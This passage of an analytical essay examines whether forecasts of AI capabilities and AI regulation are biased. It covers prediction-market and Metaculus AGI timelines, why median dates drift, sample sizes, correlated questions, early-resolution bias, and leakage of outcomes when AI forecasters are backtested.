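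A study dominated by elections would also barely detect a general tendency to expect too much or too little from legislators, which is the error that matters most here. Some candidate always wins an election, just as some company always leads a ranking, so Yes cannot be overpriced by much on every candidate at once. But if Congress passes nothing, every contract on a new law resolves No, so Yes can be overpriced on all of them.

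### After the midterms

Kalshi's contract has less than four weeks left and will very probably resolve No. In September, *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) described the chance to act before the November elections as essentially gone. There was still no comprehensive federal law on 2 December (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The remaining chances of a law that would count are slim. Some members of Congress want tighter export controls in the annual defence bill, but those concern chips, while Kalshi's rules are about products that use language models. A No would be unsurprising whether the true chance in April was 8% or 20%, so it will be weak evidence about which figure was better.

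The elections changed the outlook for later deadlines. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. The new majorities should make a federal law more likely, but Democrats still lack the 60 Senate votes that most bills need and the two-thirds majorities in both chambers needed to override a veto. They also disagree about who should write the law. Some incoming committee leaders oppose a special AI panel because it would take work away from them.

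A bill can change substantially before a vote. The June draft of the FRONTIER Act, the leading House bill, would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In November one of its two sponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed a version that would let stricter state laws stand. A contract about federal AI regulation might resolve Yes under either version, though the two would have nearly opposite effects on the states.

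The new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, two days after Kalshi's deadline. If Congress passes a law requiring safety checks that spring, the Kalshi contract will already have resolved No, and researchers studying such contracts would count it as a case of traders expecting regulation too early. In October 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 25% chance that the United States would require safety checks for AI models before 20 January 2029. The same law would resolve that question Yes, and researchers would count it as a case of forecasters expecting regulation too late.

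## What do the moving dates for general AI show about bias?

The best-known AI forecasts are of when general AI will arrive, so nobody can check them against an outcome yet. The only evidence is how the dates have changed, in some cases by decades. These changes can reveal bias, because a forecaster who keeps moving her date in one direction may be ignoring something she could have known earlier. But an unbiased forecaster would have made some of these changes too, and many of the dates refer to different events.

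### One name for several events

Metaculus has two long-running questions about when general AI will arrive. A user named Anthony (2020) posted the first, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, in January 2020. It requires a single system that can, among other things, hold a convincing conversation in text and play the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. The second, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Metaculus, 2020), sets a higher standard. According to a comparison of AGI questions on Longterm Wiki, its requirements include passing a very hard Turing test, in which judges try to tell the system from a person, and enough skill with robots to assemble a model Ferrari.

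LEAP, the expert panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, defines AGI by non-physical work only. The system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must also be on sale and cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines two milestones that the AI Futures Project uses. A company has a Superhuman AI Researcher when it would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without any AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks.

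| Forecaster | What has to happen | Forecast made | Median date or chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | Weakly general AI | July–October 2026 | September 2027 |
| Metaculus | General AI, including robotics | July–October 2026 | November 2030 |
| LEAP experts | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | April–May 2026 | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| LEAP superforecasters | The same | April–May 2026 | 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
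| AI researchers (Grace's survey) | Machines outperform humans at every task | 2023 | 2047 |
| Kalshi traders | OpenAI announces AGI | About April 2026 | 44% before 2030 |
| AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI Researcher | November 2026 | 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | November 2026 | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Sentinel, a forecasting group | Superhuman AI | November 2026 | About 2028 |

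The AI Futures Project assumes that nobody deliberately slows development by much. LEAP's dates are conditional on the event happening before 2100, which the median expert gives an 80% chance. Its median date of 2050 therefore implies only about a 40% chance by then, half of the 80%. Without that condition, the experts would give even odds by a date closer to 2057.

Definitions account for much of the spread in forecast dates. In Grace's survey, the same researchers expected the full automation of labour to arrive 69 years later than machines that outperform humans at every task. Sarma and colleagues report that asking about the same milestone in different ways can change the answer by ten to fifteen years.

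Answers to a third Metaculus question show how much the robotics requirement matters. Metaculus users expect superintelligence about 28 months after weakly general AI, which would be around January 2030, ten months before their median date for general AI. Adding medians gives only a rough date, and far fewer people answered the third question. But the order could still make sense, because a system could outthink everyone before anyone connects it to a robot that can build a model car.

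### How far the dates have moved

The table gives the median dates on the two main Metaculus questions. The months are approximate for 2024 and 2025.

| Forecast made | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | About 2051 | About 2070 |
| December 2024 | 11 December 2026 | |
| February 2025 | | 4 April 2030 |
| July 2025 | 2 May 2027 | |
| October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | |
| February 2026 | | April 2033 |
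| March 2026 | | September 2032 |
| July–October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 |

Both dates moved decades earlier after 2020, then later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. The figures for 2020 come from The Decoder and TechBullion (2026), those for February and March 2026 from page copies on Longterm Wiki, and the rest from Metaculus itself.

Other forecasts also moved towards earlier dates. Between two of Grace's surveys a year apart, the median date for machines outperforming humans at every task moved 13 years earlier, and the median for the full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier. In January 2026, Kalshi traders gave OpenAI a 40% chance of achieving AGI by 2030, according to TechBullion, and about three months later they gave it 44%. Polymarket's price for AGI by 2027 was 9% in January 2026. Part of any such price may reflect the cost of tying up money until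 the market resolves, rather than what traders believe.

The AI Futures Project has revised its dates most often. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described superhuman AI arriving in 2027, the single year they thought most likely. Their median dates were somewhat later, because AI could arrive decades after the most likely year but only a couple of years before it. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI that a company would keep even if it meant losing all its human software engineers. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved their dates slightly earlier in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and wrote that they felt somewhat more confident.

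The largest change came less than three months later. Kokotajlo had given even odds of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029, and Eli Lifland's median had been about 2030. Both now expect one in 2027. Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that Sentinel had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

### Why the expected revision is zero

Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 30% chance and knows that a company will publish test results next month. Good results would raise her forecast to 40%, and poor results would lower it to 25%. If she gives good results a one-third chance, her average forecast next month will be

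⅓ × 40% + ⅔ × 25% = 30%,

which is her forecast today. If she thought good and poor results equally likely, the average would be 32.5%, and she should already be saying 32.5%. A consistent forecaster expects to change her mind, but she can't expect to change it in a particular direction. If she could, she would make the change now.

The rule concerns only the average revision, so this forecaster can be unbiased and still lower her number two times out of three, because her falls are smaller than her rises. Over five such announcements with the same odds each time, an unbiased forecaster would have about a 13% chance of five falls in a row, but only a 0.4% chance of five rises. For an event that starts out unlikely, a run of rises is therefore stronger evidence of bias than a run of falls.

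The rule also limits how often a forecast can rise a long way. Suppose someone in 2020 gave general AI a 10% chance by November 2030, and now gives it 50%, as the Metaculus median implies. If her forecasts are calibrated, 10% of the events that start at 10% will happen, as will half of those that later reach 50%. So at most one in five of the events that start at 10% can reach 50%. A rise that large is surprising but far from impossible. If she had started at 2%, it could happen at most one time in 25, and the case for bias would be much stronger.

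Several forecasts moving the same way aren't separate pieces of evidence, because forecasters react to the same strong new AI models and read each other's work. Sarma and colleagues argue that the shift to earlier dates is more credible because surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power all made it. But if the news since 2020 happened to be unusually good for AI, unbiased forecasters would all have moved to earlier dates together.

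A crowd's median can also move without anyone changing their mind. The number of forecasters on the general AI question rose from about 1,500 in early 2025 to about 1,900 in 2026, and the newcomers may hold different views. LEAP avoids this problem when it surveys the same people again. Their average rating of AI's importance by 2040 rose over nine months, but only 15% of participants raised their rating by more than a point, while 11% lowered it by that much.

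### Why a median date drifts later

The rule applies to the probability of a fixed event and to an average date, but not to a median date. Suppose general AI has a 10% chance of arriving in any given year if it hasn't arrived already. The median date is then about 6.6 years away. If general AI doesn't arrive in the first year, the median is still about 6.6 years away, so the median date has moved a year later. The average date starts at year 10. After the first year, there is a 10% chance that general AI arrived in year 1 and a 90% chance that the average has moved to year 11. The average of those two dates, weighted by their chances, is still year 10.

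This explains much of the drift on Metaculus in 2025. In about December 2024, Metaculus forecasters gave weakly general AI a 25% chance of arriving by 10 September 2025, 50% by December 2026 and 75% by October 2029. When the September date passed without such a system, the first 25% was ruled out. Half of the remaining 75% is 37.5%, so the new median should have been the date by which the old forecast reached 62.5%, somewhere in the first half of 2028. The actual median in October 2025 was 17 October 2027. This was ten months later than the old median but earlier than the old forecast implied, so forecasters had become slightly more optimistic about AI since December.

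The date for general AI moved three years later between February 2025 and February 2026, and the same calculation explains about two of those years. It also implies that forecasters became considerably more optimistic than the later changes in dates suggest. From October 2025 to the summer or early autumn of 2026, the date for weakly general AI moved only six weeks earlier, but nearly a year without a qualifying system should have moved it later. These estimates are rough because they treat a changing crowd as one person.

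### Are the earlier dates better?

Today's forecasters expect general AI much sooner than the crowd did in 2020. If they are right, the 2020 crowd underestimated AI progress, which is the opposite of what the first half of the claim under test predicts. But the revision alone doesn't show which forecast is more accurate. If general AI arrives in 2060, the 2020 median of about 2070 will have been about ten years too late, and the current median about thirty years too early.

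The Decoder once reported a Metaculus median of January 2026 for weakly general AI. The median was 18 October 2025 when a Manifold user created *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* Both dates passed with the Metaculus question still open. They count as one miss because they are forecasts for the same question, and its wording may be partly responsible. One Manifold trader bet against the milestone because it required a unified system that could play Montezuma's Revenge, not because they thought AI was progressing slowly.

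Resolved questions on AI capabilities support the earlier dates, since most forecasts of test scores and revenue were too low. Even *AI 2027*, a scenario of unusually fast progress, was only moderately too fast. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. At 65%, the leap from automated coding to superintelligence that they had set in 2027 would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. The scenario's revenue forecast was too low. Todd points out that it had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

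The November revision depends heavily on one report. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model, which predicted the fastest progress, had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4%.

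One such surprise doesn't show that the model was biased, and METR's estimate is uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up of 1.3 to 3 times, and at the low end the part due to AI would be only about 1.2 times. Lifland and colleagues tried several ways of extending the new trend, and most gave dates between early 2027 and mid-2028. This agreement is limited support for those dates, because several of the methods start from METR's estimate. Others use reports from AI companies' staff, which Lifland and colleagues acknowledge may be too optimistic.

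Some critics think the revision came too late, and others think it went too far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi asks what people had expected METR to report from inside Anthropic, given what the company was already saying about its pace. His criticism applies the zero-expected-revision rule, under which anyone who could have guessed that the report would bring their date forward should have moved it beforehand. He also worries that some people are now overreacting, and puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 a little below 50%.

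Naam argues that the new dates are too early, because the tasks that models inside OpenAI and Google can reliably complete are much shorter than benchmark trends suggest. His argument has little bearing on METR's report, because METR's estimate is about Anthropic and he used little or no data from Anthropic, which had not published comparable figures. Both findings could be true if Anthropic is ahead, or if AI speeds up research considerably while still failing at long tasks.

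### Do better short-run forecasters have better long-run views?

Following the forecasters with the best short-run records may not help in choosing between early and late dates. In the 2022 existential-risk tournament, the same people answered questions about the next few years and about the rest of the century. The organisers sorted them into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 resolved questions, then compared the groups' views on the risks to humanity by 2100. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the correlations between accuracy and long-run beliefs were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate forecasters were not consistently more or less worried than the others.

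This doesn't prove that short-run skill is useless for long-run questions. Many of the 38 questions were about other subjects, such as energy and weapons, where a participant who understood AI well could have lost her advantage. The accuracy scores are also noisy, which makes a real correlation harder to detect. And the long-run beliefs were about catastrophes, not about when general AI will arrive, and people who agree on the date can still disagree about the danger.

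More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%.

### Asking a future panel

The Bostrom question relies on a person's later judgement instead of a fixed test, which is useful because fixed tests become outdated. In 2020, a system that could play Montezuma's Revenge and pass several exams may have seemed certain to be general, but an AI could now transform office work without anyone having tested it on the game. LEAP therefore asks its participants to predict what a majority of the panel will say.

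This method has its own problems. Traders may not trust the judges. One reader of the Manifold market refused to bet because they thought the "industry experts" who would decide the result were biased. On LEAP, the forecasters are also the judges, and someone who has publicly predicted AGI in 2050 may be slow to agree that it exists in 2030. The institute also plans monthly surveys only through 2028, so somebody would have to reconvene the panel for a vote in the 2040s.

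Answers to panel questions are also easy to misread, as the institute found with its first LEAP results. The survey asked experts what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario, in December 2030, as the closest match to reality. The average expert predicted 23% for "rapid" AI progress and 28% for slow progress, but the institute reported these predicted vote shares as the chances of each scenario by 2030.

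Suppose an expert is certain that 23% of the panel will choose rapid progress, 28% slow progress and 49% the moderate scenario in between. She answers 23% for rapid progress, although she thinks it has no chance of winning the vote. A second expert sees a 23% chance of events so dramatic that the whole panel chooses rapid progress, and a 77% chance that nobody does. He also answers 23%, but only his answer matches the probability he gives to the panel choosing rapid progress. After readers pointed out the mistake, the institute reworded the result as a share of panelists.

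The AGI question from spring 2026 avoids this confusion by asking for the probability that more than half of the panel will agree. The answer still combines a forecast of AI with a forecast of the panel. An expert who is 95% sure that AI will meet the standard before 2100, and thinks there is an 84% chance that most of the panel would then agree, should answer about 80%, which is the median the institute reported. An expert who is certain the panel would agree, but only 80% sure that AI will meet the standard, should give the same answer.

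## What kind of track record could settle the question?

Researchers could score hundreds of short-term forecasts, though nobody can yet score a forecast that general AI will arrive in 2047. Sarma and colleagues call for frequent tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away, with calibration records for machine-learning researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets. These records could test both halves of the claim if they cover enough questions and the questions are a fair sample.

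### Choosing and coding the questions

Researchers should write a rule for which questions qualify, then list every question that meets it before looking at any outcomes. The rule might cover every yes-or-no AI question that opens on Kalshi, Polymarket, Manifold or Metaculus in 2027, has a deadline 6 to 24 months later, and draws at least 20 participants in its first month. This keeps researchers from choosing memorable surprises, a weakness of Todd's list of forecasts that AI had overtaken. The rule counts only the first month's participants because a question may attract a crowd later, once the event looks likely.

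Writing new questions from old news is no substitute, because news stories mostly report things that happened. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) cites one such dataset, which includes a question nobody would think to ask in advance, about whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024.

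Two people who don't know the results should label each question as capability or governance. Otherwise, a researcher who believes that people overrate AI could count a late model release as a capability question and an on-time one as a business decision. Releases and announcements need a separate class because they depend on a company's plans as well as its technology. Contracts on which company tops a ranking should be left out, since some company will top it however fast AI advances.

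The same two people mark which answer to each question means "faster", so that opposite errors don't cancel. "Yes" usually means faster, but it means slower on a contract about postponing a rule. If that contract costs 20 cents, the coded forecast is an 80% chance that the rule arrives on time. In *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions*, Charles Dillon reversed three questions. He left out four others that had little to do with the pace of AI, such as whether someone would publish a paper suggesting that we live in a simulation.

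Researchers should also record each question's original wording. If traders like to buy Yes, as Bartlett and O'Hara found on Kalshi, they will overprice both "the rule will take effect" and "the rule will be postponed". If they expect too much regulation, they will overprice only the first.

The study also has to take each forecast at a fixed time, such as 30 days after a question opens, so that nobody can choose a date that gives the answer they want. Even a few days can matter. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that market prices for ForecastBench questions had a Brier score of 0.084, while prices for the same questions ten days later scored 0.077.

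Reading forecasts a fixed number of days after each question opens is safer than reading them at a fixed fraction of the question's life. A quarter of the life of a two-year question is six months if nothing happens, but one month if the event happens after four months and ends the question. Researchers using a fixed fraction would therefore read the early Yes questions sooner than the others, often before their prices had risen, and the forecasts would look too low.

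Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) compares forecasts by experts, Metaculus users and AI systems. Because platforms sometimes backdate a question's closing date to the day of the event, it uses the date on which Metaculus recorded each resolution or cancellation.

Finally, the sample has to include cancelled, ambiguous and overdue questions. The person who wrote many of Metaculus's AI questions told Dillon that he would resolve up to 40 overdue ones within weeks, but eighteen months later he hadn't done so. Suppose the average forecast on 100 questions is 40%, and 30 resolve Yes, 60 resolve No and the platform cancels 10. Without the cancelled questions, the Yes rate is 33%. It would be 30% if all ten counted as No, and 40% if they all counted as Yes, which would match the average forecast and remove the apparent bias. A study should report this range, or have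 independent judges who haven't seen the forecasts decide the outcomes.

Wrongly resolved questions can also make accurate forecasts look miscalibrated. Paleka and colleagues cite an error rate of 1–5% for one set of questions that an AI search tool resolved. If 3% of results are wrong at random, events with a true chance of 5% will appear to happen 7.7% of the time, so accurate forecasts of 5% will look too low.

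### Measuring the direction of the error

With every question coded, directional bias is the average of outcome minus forecast:

directional bias = (1/n) × Σ (outcome − forecast)

The outcome is 1 if the "faster" answer was right and 0 if it wasn't. A benchmark question at 60% that resolves Yes contributes +0.40. The postponement contract at 20 cents implies an 80% chance of the "faster" answer, no postponement, so it contributes −0.80 if the government postpones the rule. A positive average means events moved faster than forecast. If the claim under test is right, the average should be negative for capability questions and positive for governance questions. For Dillon's 41 events, the average was (11 − 17.5) / 41, or −16 percentage points.

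Part of any bias in AI forecasts may be the usual longshot error, the mispricing of unlikely outcomes that occurs in markets on many subjects. Researchers can separate it from errors specific to AI by matching each AI question with questions on other subjects that had the same price, time horizon and exchange.

### How many questions would be enough?

Suppose a group of contracts costs 40 cents each, and researchers want to know whether the true rate is lower. NIST's *Sample sizes required*, part of a handbook from the American standards agency, covers this type of problem. For a price p₀ and a true rate p₁, the number of independent questions needed is

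n = [ (1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀) ]²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. For a price of 40% and a true rate of 30%, the top of the fraction is 0.960 + 0.385 = 1.345. Dividing by the gap of 0.10 and squaring gives about 180 questions.

| Price | True rate | Independent questions needed |
|---|---|---|
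| 40% | 20% | About 40 |
| 40% | 30% | About 180 |
| 40% | 35% | About 740 |
| 20% | 30% | About 140 |
| 10% | 5% | About 240 |

Detecting a gap half as large takes roughly four times as many questions. Metaculus scored 64 yes-or-no AI questions in 2023. If all of them had been forecast at 40%, a study could reliably detect only a gap of about 16 points or more. With Dillon's 41 questions, it would miss a 16-point gap over 40% of the time. If AI contracts have the 4.5-point bias that Bartlett and O'Hara found in contracts on single companies and people, a study would need about 900 contracts at 40% to detect it.

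These figures assume that every forecast gives the same probability. A mix of probabilities requires somewhat fewer questions, because outcomes vary less when forecasts are further from 50%. If half the contracts cost 20 cents and half cost 60, about 150 would be enough to detect a 10-point gap. The claims about AI progress and AI regulation need separate samples, because capability questions don't test whether people misjudge governments.

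### When one event settles many questions

Questions that a single model release can settle together provide less evidence than unrelated ones. The statistician Leslie Kish worked out how much such links weaken a survey, and *GYROval* (2026), a paper on cultural values in language models, restates his formula. Applied to forecasting questions, it gives

effective number = n / (1 + ρ(m − 1))

where m is the average number of questions in a group and ρ is the correlation between forecast errors within a group. If 180 questions come in groups of six and the correlation is 0.5, the effective number is 180 / 3.5, or about 51. To get back to 180, researchers would need 630 questions spread over 105 model releases.

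*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which use the data to estimate the effect of links between questions. If the errors in each group are identical, each group counts as a single observation. The choice of groups matters. When Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe grouped Polymarket contracts by event, their result for longshots reversed. According to *GYROval*, the method also tends to understate uncertainty when there are fewer than about 50 groups. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns more generally against the usual normal-curve intervals with fewer than a few hundred data points. For a small sample, a simulation like the one Metaculus ran would be safer if it made linked questions resolve together.

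Even separate model releases aren't fully independent. Astral Codex Ten suggests that the underestimates of AI progress between 2022 and 2026 may be one large failure, because all AI capabilities are correlated. If every pair of questions in a period had a correlation of just 0.05, 1,000 questions would provide about as much information as 20 independent ones, and adding thousands more would barely help.

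The remedy is to repeat the study over several periods. Paleka and colleagues recommend changing both the forecast dates and the outcome dates. Otherwise a single event, such as the 2024 presidential election, could determine the results of every period.

State legislatures could supply many of the separate decisions needed to test forecasts of AI regulation, whereas questions about Congress all depend on the same few hundred people. Researchers could draw bills at random from the thousand or more that mention AI each year and ask forecasters how likely each one is to become law. If forecasters gave the bills an average chance of 12% and 17% became law, detecting the difference would take about 360 bills, or more if states copied each other's bills.

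### Questions that end early

At the start of 2025, a perfect forecaster might give each of 100 unrelated events a 30% chance of happening before 2030. If the chance is the same every year until the event happens, about 13 of the events will happen by the end of 2026, and their questions will resolve Yes. The other 87 questions will still be open, because they can't resolve No until the deadline. Anyone who scores only the resolved questions will find that events with a 30% forecast happened 100% of the time.

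The error is harder to notice in a mixed sample. If we add 100 questions with deadlines in 2026, also forecast at 30%, and 30 of them resolve Yes, the sample has 113 resolved questions and 43 Yes results, a rate of 38%. The forecasts were perfectly calibrated but look eight points too low.

Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, simulated a perfect forecaster with 100,000 events. The forecasts looked too low whenever some of the deadlines were still in the future. Of the 2,018 Metaculus questions he then examined, all resolved by August 2024, only 35 had deadlines after that month, including one on whether the Taliban would capture the presidential palace in Kabul by September 2026. Those 35 questions raised the share of Yes results for a given forecast by 1.47 percentage points. Metaculus corrects for this bias in its public track record.

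The distortion could be much larger for AI because so many AI questions have distant deadlines. For example, the LEAP experts' FrontierMath forecast for 2030 has already proved too low, but nobody can be sure that a 2030 forecast is too high until 2030. Any list of 2030 forecasts that have already failed will therefore consist mostly of underestimates.

Governance questions can also resolve No early, for example if a governor vetoes a bill months before the question's deadline. A sample of resolved questions could then contain too many No outcomes, which would make the forecast probabilities of regulation look too high.

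The simplest remedy is a fixed cohort, in which researchers score only questions whose deadlines have passed and count early and late results alike. This method removed the bias in Lehmann's simulation, but researchers have to wait until 2030 to score the "before 2030" questions.

Survival analysis allows earlier scoring. Medical researchers use it when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. It treats an open question as evidence that the event hasn't happened yet. In the example above, a 30% chance before 2030 implies a 13% chance by the end of 2026. By then, 13 of the 100 events have happened, matching the forecast, so the directional bias is zero.

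That calculation assumes the chance is the same every year. A forecaster who expected AI to accelerate might have put most of her 30% in 2029 and only 5% before the end of 2026. Then 13 early events would suggest that her probabilities were too low. Lehmann therefore prefers forecasts that give a probability for each period. Metaculus questions that ask for a date already provide this, as do Polymarket contracts with a series of deadlines for the same event. Dillon used the same idea when he checked how many of the open date questions should have resolved by 2021.

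### What should the crowd have to beat?

Even an unbiased crowd may be no more useful than a simple formula. For benchmark scores, one formula assumes no change and another extends the recent trend. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament had trouble beating the trend formula. Researchers have to choose in advance which trend to extend, because an older and a newer trend can produce very different forecasts, as they did for METR's time horizons.

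Extrapolating a trend gives a single number, which researchers must turn into a probability using the errors of past extrapolations. If a trend points to a score of 85% and the errors follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of five points, the chance of reaching 90% is about 16%.

For bills, the formula is the share of similar bills that became law. Similar bills should come from the same jurisdiction and have reached the same stage, since a bill on a governor's desk is far more likely to become law than one just introduced.

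Paleka and colleagues use a conclave of 100 cardinals to show how such a formula can look better calibrated than an informed forecaster. Giving each cardinal a 1% chance of becoming pope is perfectly calibrated. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five favourites, one of whom wins, and 0.5% to each of the others. Her calibration is worse, because one in five of her 10% forecasts came true, but her Brier score is better (0.0085 against 0.0099, where lower is better). A study therefore needs to measure directional bias to find a consistent error, and to use the Brier score to compare the crowd with the alternatives.

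Small differences in Brier score can easily be due to luck. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) calculates that when two forecasters' probabilities typically differ by ten points, a gap in their scores over 100 questions must exceed 0.02 to be convincing. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) estimates that an 80% chance of detecting a true advantage of 0.02 over the market price requires about 350 questions, and that an advantage of 0.01 requires about four times as many.

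Few forecasters beat the market price. ForecastBench shows its participants a recent market price for each market question, so they could copy it. Of the 527 human and AI entries that Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than that price. None clearly beat it after he allowed for the number of tests. The superforecasters' median and an AI system from the company Cassi came closest.

### AI forecasters as a comparison

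On 5 September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. The Cup is a seasonal contest in forecasting a wide range of events. Other AIs came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times. Jeffrey Liang spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars developing the winning AI.

The contest covers only four months, and its human entrants aren't necessarily the world's best. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, compares such wins to exhibition results. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that AI had reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench, but the human forecasts in that comparison date from 2024. Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts, adds that when many AI systems are tested often, one of them has a good chance of passing by luck.

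AI forecasters are still useful as a comparison because they don't tie up money or gamble for fun, and their developers can rerun them on past questions using a snapshot of the information available at the time. Suppose a market gave each milestone in a set a 40% chance, an AI working from the same information gave each 30%, and 30% of them happened. The market's error was probably avoidable. If the AI also said 40%, the shortfall may be due to chance or to a bias that people and AI share.

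Human and AI forecasters show signs of a shared bias. Astral Codex Ten reports that in summer 2026 both gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well six general-purpose models could estimate the dates of scientific advances. All six gave dates that were too late on average, with median errors ranging from four months to more than two years.

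Early-resolution bias explains at least part of that result. All the advances had happened by March 2026, so even a perfect forecaster would tend to date them too late, because it would put some probability on later dates. A question about the future avoids this problem. In April 2026, when the best score on OSWorld-Verified was 79.6%, Wu and colleagues asked models when it would reach 83%. All of them named a date later than May, when Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.4%. Their forecasts were again too late, though this is only one question.

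AI systems may also copy human forecasts. On ForecastBench's index, always answering 50% scores 50 and copying the market price scores 70.9. The typical score of the site's own baseline models rose from 51.5 to 68.1 when they were given the market price. An AI forecaster is an independent comparison only if it had no access to the crowd's forecast, and its training data may include old forecasts.

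### Leaked outcomes

The main threat to reruns is that the AI's training data may include the outcome. Developers may state a training cutoff, the date when that data is supposed to end, but Paleka and colleagues found that such dates are unreliable. A version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 correctly dated a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping to 15 November 2023 when a prompt gave its cutoff as November. The answer may have been a guess, since newspapers were already discussing a possible visit in October.

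Search engines also leak information about later events, because those events can make old pages rank higher. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and allowed only pages from before December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous during the pandemic.

The choice of questions can also reveal the answer. A forecaster who knows in 2025 that someone is scoring the question "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100?" can infer that the answer is No, because it could not have resolved Yes before 2026, when she would have turned 100. If a question about an AI milestone before 2030 has already resolved in 2026, the answer is almost certainly Yes. At least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset and 10% in another revealed their answers this way. A fixed cohort removes these clues as well as early-resolution bias.

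Even a partial leak has a large effect. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) models a leaked forecast as a mixture of the outcome and the forecast the AI would have made without the leak. If that forecast was 40% and the event happened, a leak that moves it halfway to the outcome raises it to 70%. The squared error falls by 75%, from 0.36 to 0.09. The gap between forecast and outcome, which is used to calculate directional bias, falls by half, from 60 points to 30. The AI then looks less biased than it is, and the crowd looks worse by comparison. The effect is greatest for well-reported surprises, such as an unexpected advance in AI.

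The standard check for leakage compares an AI's scores on questions that resolved before and after its training cutoff. Zhang and Stadie proved that this comparison can't measure leakage, because an AI legitimately knows more about events close to its cutoff than about later ones. They tested five leading models only on questions that resolved after the models' cutoffs, and four still did better on the older questions, a difference the standard check would count as leakage.

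They propose two better tests. One checks whether error jumps exactly at the AI's training cutoff, because legitimate knowledge fades gradually while memorised outcomes stop abruptly. The other compares the AI with a similar model whose cutoff came before all the outcomes. Any extra advantage for the AI on the older questions suggests a leak. Both tests need a trustworthy cutoff date for at least one model.

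Collecting forecasts before the outcomes exist avoids the problem. On Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's Foresight Arena, before the deadline, each AI submits a code computed from its probabilities. It reveals the probabilities afterwards, so it can't change them or copy a rival's. But a study of questions that open during 2027, with deadlines up to 24 months later, couldn't report its full results until the end of 2029.
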